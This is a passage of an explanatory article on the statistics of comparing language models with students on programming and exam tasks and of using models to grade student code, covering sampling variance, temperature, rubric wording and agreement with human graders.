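The paper describes its data as 300 data points, three marks for each of 100 reports. The markers agreed closely, so the extra marks reduce marking errors but are no substitute for more reports. Each AI category has only ten reports, all from one model and one set of prompts. The standard error for each category therefore shows how much the average would change if the researchers ran the same prompts again, but not how much it would change with different prompts. The 9-point gain for GPT-4 suggests that the effect of the prompts is much larger.

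The students' lead over these versions of GPT is fairly convincing because most of the preparation helped the models, but the size of that lead is specific to this set-up.

### Eight prompts for 5,579 questions

For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses in science and engineering, including computer science, at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. About 62% were multiple choice. They put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight prompting strategies. Some asked only for an answer, some asked for the reasoning first, and some had the model criticize and revise its answer. GPT-4 also graded most of the written answers.

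GPT-4's score depended on how the researchers combined the eight results:

| Rule | GPT-4's score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Direct question | 55.9 |
| Reasoning first | 65.1 |
| Most common result of the eight strategies | 65.8 |
| Best result of the eight strategies | 85.1 |

Borges and colleagues present 65.8% as the score a user who knows nothing about the subject could get. This is reasonable for multiple choice, where the user can count which option comes up most often. But for written answers they took the most common grade, and a student has no grades to count before handing in an answer. If five of the eight answers are correct, this rule gives full marks, while a student who picks one of the eight at random has only a 5 in 8 chance of getting them.

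The 85.1% figure assumes that someone always picks the best answer. Borges and colleagues argue that a student with partial knowledge might recognize a correct answer without being able to produce it. That is plausible for some questions, but the study did not test this.

Random guessing can also produce a high score under this rule. On a question with four options, eight independent random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. On a test made up of such questions, random guessing would therefore score higher than GPT-4's 85.1%, although it would get only 25% with a single attempt per question.

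GPT-4's eight attempts were not independent, because they all came from the same model. If the model has learned the answer, most of the strategies will produce it, and a strongly learned error will recur under most of them. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 55.9% chance of success on every question, at least one would have been right 99.9% of the time. Instead, all eight failed to earn full credit on a substantial share of the questions.

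The scores could nevertheless include many lucky guesses. Suppose that all the questions had four options, and that a model always answered 57% of them correctly, chose at random on 31%, and always chose the same wrong option on the other 12%. It would score about 65% on each attempt and about 85% when any of eight attempts could count. These scores are close to GPT-4's, even though this model reliably answers little more than half of the questions. Other mixtures would also fit, and written answers are much harder to guess. Reporting the 85.1% separately for written and multiple-choice questions would show more clearly how much of it could come from luck.

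The study has direct student results for only 197 questions. GPT-4 tended to do well where students did well, but it failed some questions on which students averaged between 50% and 90%, typically ones with long mathematical derivations. It did better on questions that involved writing code.

Borges and colleagues also estimated how many courses GPT-4 would pass. Based on the most common result, it scored at least 50% on multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses and on written questions in 77%. These figures differ from real course grades because they leave out laboratory work and projects, ignore the penalties some exams impose for wrong answers, and do not weight exams and homework as the courses do. The researchers also excluded about 57% of the material they had collected, including every question with a diagram or graph, which probably raised the scores.

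### Fifty samples and fifty students

Several studies compare equal numbers of programs from the model and from students. Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, collected 50 Copilot programs for each of five Python assignments by asking for ten suggestions on five occasions. Their student data contained 4,225 submissions, from which they randomly sampled 50 per assignment. A higher share of the students' programs were correct, but Copilot's faulty programs were easier to repair.

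Fifty samples from one model with one prompt are not equivalent to fifty students, who differ in ability, preparation and misunderstandings. The samples resemble one student who takes the same exam fifty times and forgets each attempt. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues stopped at five rounds because further rounds would have produced more duplicates, and students who work separately produce duplicates much less often.

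They also point out that pass@k can be calculated for Copilot but not for students. Putting the students' counts into the formula would give the chance that a group of students could find a solution by pooling their work. If 58% of the submissions for an assignment are correct, five submissions picked at random will include a correct one about 99% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how often one student would succeed in five attempts, because a weak student may fail all five.

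The difference is clearest in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, a University College London study by Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025). They tested the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in March 2025 on all eight first-year mathematics exams. They generated five answers to each of the 33 questions, copied them out by hand, and mixed them with the students' scripts for marking. Only one question involved programming, and the model answered it almost perfectly every time, so the study is more useful for its statistics than as evidence about code.

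The model averaged 71.1 marks out of 100 and the 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard deviations were 1.5 for the model and 15.1 for the students. If both sets of marks are normally distributed, about 10% of the students scored below 50 and about 15% above 85, while the model would almost never score in either range.

Walker and colleagues built complete exam entries by combining separately generated answers, so a poor answer to one question did not make a poor answer to the next more likely. A student's marks on different questions tend to rise and fall together, so they average out less over a whole exam. The model was therefore not necessarily ten times as reliable on each question.

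If marks on different questions have a correlation of 0.4, for example, Bay and Yearick's formula for repeated attempts treats 33 questions as only about 2.4 independent ones. With a standard deviation of 20 marks on each question, the average would then have a standard deviation of 12.9, compared with 3.5 if the marks were uncorrelated. This could explain most of the difference between 1.5 and 15.1, although the model's marks also tended to vary less on individual questions. Walker and colleagues warn that the consistency may not carry over to real use, because a student who questions the model badly on one problem will probably do so on others.

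More samples from the model would hardly have made the comparison of averages more precise. Most of the sampling uncertainty comes from the students, whose average has a standard error of 1.3 marks (15.1/√128). The choice of prompt can add much more uncertainty, which extra samples from the same prompt do not reduce.

Walker and colleagues used one general instruction, which asked the model to respond as a mathematics undergraduate in a UK exam. If the model's average varied across equally reasonable instructions with a standard deviation of 5 marks, the gap between the model and the students would have a standard error of about 5.2 marks with one instruction and 2.1 with ten. A claim about what students would get from ChatGPT, unlike a claim about that exact instruction, has to include this uncertainty, especially since beginners' prompts often leave out necessary information.

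### Matching the conditions

Comparisons should also account for the conditions under which the students and the model work. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, a study at the University of Hamburg, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students a Java exercise with two problems and access to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The students averaged 13 submissions each on the first problem. About 67% of these did not compile and 22% failed the test, so roughly one in ten worked. The chatbot's solutions to the same problem were correct at a similar rate, 8.8%. However, the students could read an error message, change the program and submit it again, and 78% of them solved at least one of the two problems.

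This comparison is imperfect because 23 of the students used the chatbot and often submitted its code. The researchers also designed the exercise to be difficult for ChatGPT, so its low success rate doesn't show how well it would do on ordinary coursework. But the results do show why one sample from a model should not be compared with the final result of a student who made a dozen attempts. If students can resubmit, the model should have the same number of submissions, with the same penalties and feedback. If students submit one answer without seeing the tests, the model's answer should also be chosen without them.

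Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, came closer to giving models the same feedback as students. They gave GPT-4 the projects from an online Python course whose automatic grader explains why a submission lost marks. Students can revise their work until the deadline, so the researchers passed the grader's comments to GPT-4 and let it resubmit until it earned full marks or stopped changing its program. GPT-4 earned 71.7% of the points with its first submissions and 83.4% after feedback. GPT-3.5's score rose from 53.6% to 66.4%. The researchers assessed whether the results would be enough to pass but did not compare them with real students' marks.

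GPT-4 still lacked tools that the students had. It could not rename or move files, run a debugger, or look through a large data file. Students whose tests covered too little of a program could open a report showing the untested lines, but GPT-4 received only the percentage covered. On the project about debugging, testing and packaging, it earned 14 of 95 points at first and 42 after 34 resubmissions. A modern coding agent can do most of these things, so rerunning the same projects with only text prompts would understate what students can now get from AI.

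Missing course materials can have an even larger effect. Prather and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 385 problems from FalconCode, a collection from introductory courses at the US Air Force Academy. GPT-4 scored 45.4%, but many of the problems referred to starter code, data files or instructions that students had received and the collection did not include. Removing 149 unusable problems raised the score to 74.1%. This may be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for faults only in problems on which GPT-4 had lost marks. If GPT-4 had correctly guessed what missing starter code contained, the problem stayed in and counted as a success.

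Time is harder to match because Savelka and colleagues' projects often take students several days, while a model can write a program in seconds or minutes. If both had the same number of hours, the model could make hundreds of attempts, so an equal limit on submissions matters more than an equal time limit. Evaluators can report the time taken and the computation used separately.

Researchers also need to apply the same selection rules to students and models. The Durham student reports came from 103 students who had agreed to take part, and the London averages exclude anyone who missed an exam, so both groups may be stronger than their full classes. The Durham researchers also discarded the AI's failed plots. A comparison that drops a model's blank figures should drop the students' blank figures too, or score both as zero.

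### Students and models in 2026

The older rankings now greatly understate how models would do on introductory exercises. An instructor who classified the HumanEval problems for Prather and colleagues judged 98.8% of them suitable for a first programming course. The best current models score close to the maximum on that benchmark. Even allowing for contamination, they would probably lose few marks on the code in a typical first-year exam.

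Rahe and Maalej also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through all the required exercises of Hamburg's first-semester programming course and judged the answers by the tutors' criteria. Both models' code always compiled, and most of GPT-4's programs met the requirements, though few followed the course's style rules. They concluded that a student relying on GPT-4 could probably pass if the course accepted work remotely. The main obstacle was that tutors question students in person about their programs and reject work the students cannot explain.

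Students who work without AI are also becoming harder to find for comparison. Durham prohibited AI on its course in 2023/24, but Yeadon and colleagues could not rule out that some students had used it. If any did, the student average would partly reflect AI's performance.

Two studies from 2026 examine people working with coding agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) randomly assigned online participants to different kinds of AI help. Participants preferred agents to chatbots, and agents made them more accurate on the initial task. But agents also left them with a much poorer understanding of the code and did not make them more accurate when they later had to extend the program. Measuring only accuracy on the initial task would have missed these last two results.

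In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students used agents to build larger systems than they could have written by hand. The agents also wrote most of the specifications that were supposed to keep the students in control. The students could seldom explain or change the code, and they met the course's size target with code that did nothing. The instructors now plan to set targets by what a system does, have students draft their own specifications, and test in individual oral exams whether they can explain and change the code.

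Comparing an agent's program with one from a class where students use AI would mostly compare two uses of AI. To learn what the students contribute, a researcher could give the same project to students without AI, students with an agent, and the agent by itself, all with the same files, tests and submission limit. A follow-up task without AI would show which students could change the program they had handed in.

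## Using models to grade student code

Courses can also use models to mark the programs that students write. Pass-or-fail unit tests give a program with one small mistake the same result as one that makes no sense, but teachers often want to give partial credit. Anishka, Balachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Play the Role of a Teaching Assistant*, tested GPT-3.5 as a grader on 6,783 submissions from an introductory Python course in India. The model received the question, the marking instructions and the student's program, and returned a mark on a scale of 2 for a correct program, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Its marks differed widely from those of the teaching assistants on all three assignments.

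A grade from a model is a sample, just as a generated program is, so grading the same program again can give a different result.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a panel of teachers agrees that a program deserves 8 marks out of 10, and two models each grade it five times.

| | Five grades | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5, 6, 5, 7, 6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 8, 6, 9, 10, 7 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

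Model A is more consistent, but its average is 2.2 marks too low. Averaging five grades reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √5, to 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B. If the averages in the table are exact, the typical total error falls from 1.6 marks to 0.7 for B, but only from 2.4 to 2.2 for A. Averaging a hundred more grades from A would still leave the mark about 2.2 too low.

One submission can't show why A's marks are too low. A may be severe with everyone, or it may misread this particular program every time. Each grade can therefore be split into four parts:

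grade = deserved mark + general leniency or severity + error specific to the submission + random error

Averaging repeated grades reduces only the random variation between them. A teacher who knows how harshly a model grades can correct for that by adding the same amount to every student's mark. Neither step helps a student who writes an unusual but correct loop that the model always marks as wrong.

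Researchers estimate severity by averaging the signed errors over many submissions, so marks that are too high offset marks that are too low. The average absolute error ignores the signs and includes all three kinds of error.

### Five grades for every notebook

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, measured how much model-assigned grades vary in a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students submitted notebooks, which combine code, its output, plots and written analysis. A model graded related questions together against a rubric, a list of criteria with the marks for each, and an instructor reviewed the grades before students saw them. To measure the variation, the researchers had each of four OpenAI models grade 23 students' submissions for one assignment five times.

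| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |
| gpt-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |

The first and last percentages in the table correspond to 15 students and 3 students, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A fairly small difference per question can produce this gap, because the assignment had 26 questions and a changed grade on any of them can change the total. If the questions varied independently, a model that repeated its grade on 98.4% of them would give about 65% of students the same total all five times. A model that repeated its grade on 92.5% would do so for about 13%.

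Hajizada and colleagues attribute the pattern to temperature. The gpt-4.1 model accepts a temperature of 0, while the gpt-5 models they used require at least 1. They advise against grading with models that do not support low temperatures unless there are extra stability checks and human review.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate temperature. The gpt-5 models were also trained differently from the gpt-4.1 models, and they reason before they answer, which gives chance more opportunities to change the result. Either difference could produce the same pattern. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini also accepts a temperature of 0, yet more than half of the students got different totals from it. Running gpt-4.1 at both 0 and 1 would test the effect of temperature directly.

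The study also compared only the two gpt-4.1 models' grades with human marks, so it does not show whether gpt-5's grades, averaged over five runs, would be more or less accurate than a single grade from gpt-4.1.

### Changing only the temperature

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, at different temperatures. They used two exams from KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, for which two people had independently graded every submission. In the computer vision exam, 570 students answered three programming questions worth 35 points in total. The model graded each answer five times at each temperature, and the researchers compared its average grades with the average of the two human grades. The last two columns give the errors in points out of 35.

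| Temperature | Median standard deviation per question | Average absolute error | Average signed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.38 | −1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 3.51 | −2.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 3.60 | −2.32 |

Temperature affected how much the grades varied, and at 0 the five grades for each answer were identical. But averaging five varied grades brought the model no closer to the human graders than a single grade at temperature 0 did. If each question has a standard deviation of 0.76 and the questions vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the average of five totals has one of about 0.6. That is small compared with an error of 3.6 points, so most of the error must have been the same in every run.

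At temperature 0, the model's grades were perfectly repeatable on the first exam, but on the second, a machine learning test taken by 1,038 students, it gave identical grades in all five runs for only 59.3% of the answers. A stability test on one exam therefore can't guarantee stable grades on another. As with generated code, rounding differences on the server may cause the variation.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to 1,151 structured physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The average error was 11.0% to 11.2% of the available marks when the prompt included the official solution, and 18.5% to 19.7% when it did not. About nine in ten answers received the same mark in all five runs at temperature 0.

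Most of these questions were worth only one or two marks, so the grades could not vary much. When the same model marked physics essays at temperature 0, none of the 60 scripts received the same total in all six runs. The consistency of grades for code with partial credit may fall anywhere between these two cases, so it needs to be tested separately.

### Agreement among models and with teachers

*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) compared how 18 models graded 6,081 student answers from an introductory programming course in Poland. Each answer earned 1 for correct, 0.5 for almost correct or 0 for incorrect. The models had to work out their own solution, then compare it with the student's.

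The table shows five of the models. The measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades are identical. It falls when graders rank the answers differently or when one grades more generously than the other.

| Grader | Average grade | Agreement with teachers | Agreement with the models' most common grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 0.726 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.608 | 0.470 | 0.664 |
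| GPT-4o | 0.511 | 0.438 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.434 | 0.392 | 0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.888 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.290 | 0.204 | 0.599 |

Most of the 18 models agreed closely with the models' most common grade, although each model's own grade counted towards it. The models agreed with teachers moderately at best, and all of them were stricter than the teachers. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed most with the teachers but second least with the other models, ahead of only GPT-4.1 nano.

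The difference in strictness explains only part of the gap. If Claude Opus 4.1 had ranked the answers exactly as the teachers did and marked them all 0.31 lower, its agreement with them would have been about 0.78. It was 0.382, so the model and the teachers must also have disagreed about which answers were better.

The models could agree with each other and still be wrong. They learned from similar text, so they may misread student code in the same ways or be equally strict about what counts as almost correct. Jukiewicz points out that the teachers' grades may also be wrong, because teachers get tired and can be too lenient. Agreement statistics therefore can't show whether the models or the teachers are right. In this course, a correct program had to run as expected and meet all the test conditions, so running the disputed programs would settle many cases. A second panel of teachers could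 grade the rest without seeing the earlier marks.

Correlation can be even more misleading, because it can be high even when one grader is much stricter than the other. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro graded 73 final exams from an object-oriented programming course in Turkey. Their totals had a correlation of 0.91, but GPT-4o's average was 36.1 and Gemini's was 43.6. With a pass mark of 40, GPT-4o would have failed more than half of the class and Gemini fewer than half. When Hajizada and colleagues regraded old lab tests with gpt-4.1, the model's totals on one 130-point test had a correlation of 0.93 with the staff's but differed from them by an average of 26.3 points.

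A school might have several models grade everything and send a teacher only the work on which the models disagree. Yeadon and colleagues found that, on the structured physics questions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement between models contained 59% of the total marking error. On the plots from the Durham physics course, however, selecting by disagreement was no better than selecting at random. Models can also agree on a wrong grade, so a teacher should check a random sample of the grades on which they agree.

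### How consistent human graders are

On the KAUST vision exam, the two people who graded each submission differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Ten fixed pairs of graders shared the work, and the average difference within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. On one submission, the two totals differed by 24.1 points. In six of the ten pairs, one grader was consistently harsher than the other, so a student's expected mark depended partly on who graded the work.

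Comparing a model with the average of two people gives it an advantage, because averaging removes some of the human error. Suppose that each person's random error has a variance of σ² and the model's error has a variance of τ², with all the errors independent and no difference in severity. The variances of the two differences are:

one person and the other: 2σ²

the model and the average of two people: τ² + σ²/2

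A model can match the disagreement between two people even when the variance of its error, τ², is 50% larger than the variance of theirs, σ².

Habibullah and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, measuring each model's distance from the two human graders separately. GPT-5.5 differed from the individual graders by 2.81 points on average, statistically no different from the 2.61 points between the two people, although it differed from their average by only 2.43. Gemini 3 Flash did better than a person on both measures, differing by 2.08 points from the individual graders and 1.64 from their average. It would therefore add less disagreement to the team than another person would. Its grades aren't necessarily more correct, because both people may share a mistake.

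People also vary when they grade the same work again. In the Turkish course, two people graded 30 answers to a question worth 15 points, then graded them again some days later. One averaged 6.8 and then 7.1, and the other averaged 9.0 and then 8.8. Each grader's average hardly changed, so the gap between them remained. Aytutuldu and colleagues describe the models as more consistent than the people in one passage and GPT-4o as less consistent in another, so it is unclear from their study whether models or people grade more consistently.

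### How rubrics and prompts change grades

The wording of the grading instructions can affect scores far more than random variation does. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble to their prompt telling the model to be harsh and award the minimum defensible score, ending with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the vision exam, 14 of 17 open models then had an average error of more than 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave zero to at least 90% of the students.

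The rules about credit caused most of the damage. Calling the grader "fair" instead of "harsh" made little difference when those rules stayed in place, while the last sentence alone made two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, give nearly everyone zero. That sentence also required a judgment the models couldn't make reliably, because the students' code was never run and the researchers had removed its saved output from the prompt.

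In one case, both human graders gave an answer 12 out of 12 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave it 0, even though the model's explanation listed partial credits that added up to 10 points. Of the 437 answers to that question that the model marked 0, 20% had a similar contradiction between the score and the explanation. A teacher who read only the scores would have missed it.

Leading closed models still graded sensibly with the preamble, but more strictly. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17. On the machine learning exam, however, the preamble made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 11.1 to 5.6 points out of about 65, because it had been grading far too generously and the harsh instructions offset much of that. A teacher can't rely on the same offset on another exam.

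Giving the model a reference solution also affects its grades. Without one, Flash-Lite went from marking the vision exam 1.8 points too low on average to 3.3 points too high. But a wrong solution can be worse than none. When Yeadon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately wrong physics solutions, its average error was 24.9% of the available marks, compared with 12.0% without a solution and 6.5% with the right one. A mistake in a programming teacher's solution could plausibly cause students' code to be misgraded in the same way.

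A rubric based on a correct solution can still be too narrow, for example if it requires students to prepare the data the same way as that solution. Hajizada and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite such criteria to accept equivalent methods, and an instructor checks the result. They say this made grading more consistent, but they do not compare grades with and without it.

Another choice is whether the model should grade the program directly or repair it first and deduct marks for the repairs. *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (Memon and Mohamed, 2025) compared the two methods using GPT-4 and short Java programs that another model wrote to imitate students' work. It also tested 10-point and 100-point rubrics. The table gives average scores out of 10.

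| Grader | Poor programs | Moderate programs | Good programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10-point rubric | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Direct, 100-point rubric | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Repair first, 10-point rubric | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| Repair first, 100-point rubric | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

In every group, the model's average grade was higher and further from the teaching assistants' average when it repaired programs first than when it graded them directly. One likely reason is that the repair prompt started from a perfect score and subtracted marks, so a program with a few easily fixed errors could score well even if the student had understood little. Memon and Mohamed write that repairing first with the 100-point rubric often came within 0.5 points of the teaching assistants, but the averages they report differ by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The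 finer rubric also raised the model's average in every group, but brought it closer to the teaching assistants' only for direct grading of good programs. Repairing first may still produce more useful feedback, since it shows students how to fix their code, but the study did not test whether they learned more.

An appeal changes the prompt too, because the model reads the student's argument along with the answer. Students in the Turkish course made 185 appeals, which language models helped to review, and 137 changed the grade. The average appealed grade rose from 21.6% to 34.4%. Students mostly appeal when a grade seems too low, so a second grade would tend to be higher even without an argument. For that reason, the changes don't show that 74% of the original grades were wrong. Regrading the same answers without the students' arguments would show how much of the rise came from chance.

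Training can make a model less sensitive to its instructions. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks. On vision exams from students not included in the training, the average error was between 1.75 and 2.01 points, and harsh instructions raised the error by at most 0.32 points on either exam. This method needs a large set of past answers with reliable marks, which many courses lack.

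### What a grading study needs to report

To tell which courses a result applies to, readers need to know how the researchers produced the grades. A study should name the exact model and its settings, publish the full prompt, rubric and reference solution, and state whether the model saw the program's output or test results. Jukiewicz published the prompt but did not report the temperature or the number of repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the models' grades would change if the grading were repeated.

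Measuring random error requires repeated grades, but researchers can have the model grade every submission once and only a random sample five times. They should report the average signed error and the average absolute error, both in marks, because a correlation alone doesn't show whether the model grades too harshly or too leniently. Results for each question are also useful because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. Testing several prompts that instructors might write would show whether the results depend on the wording.

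At least two people should independently grade the submissions used for comparison, and the study should report how much their grades differed. If the researchers want to make a general claim, the submissions should come from real students in more than one course, since regrading the same work can't make up for a narrow selection.

A study also has to report what happened when grading failed. On the machine learning exam, adding worked examples to Flash-Lite's prompt caused grading to fail for 334 students. Human graders had given those students an average of 32.8 points, compared with 28.0 for the rest, so the remaining students no longer represented the class.

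Finally, the study should test the procedure the course will use. If the course will grade each program once, the study should measure the error of a single grade, even if an average of five would be more accurate. If a teacher will review the grades, the study should measure the final marks and the time the review takes.
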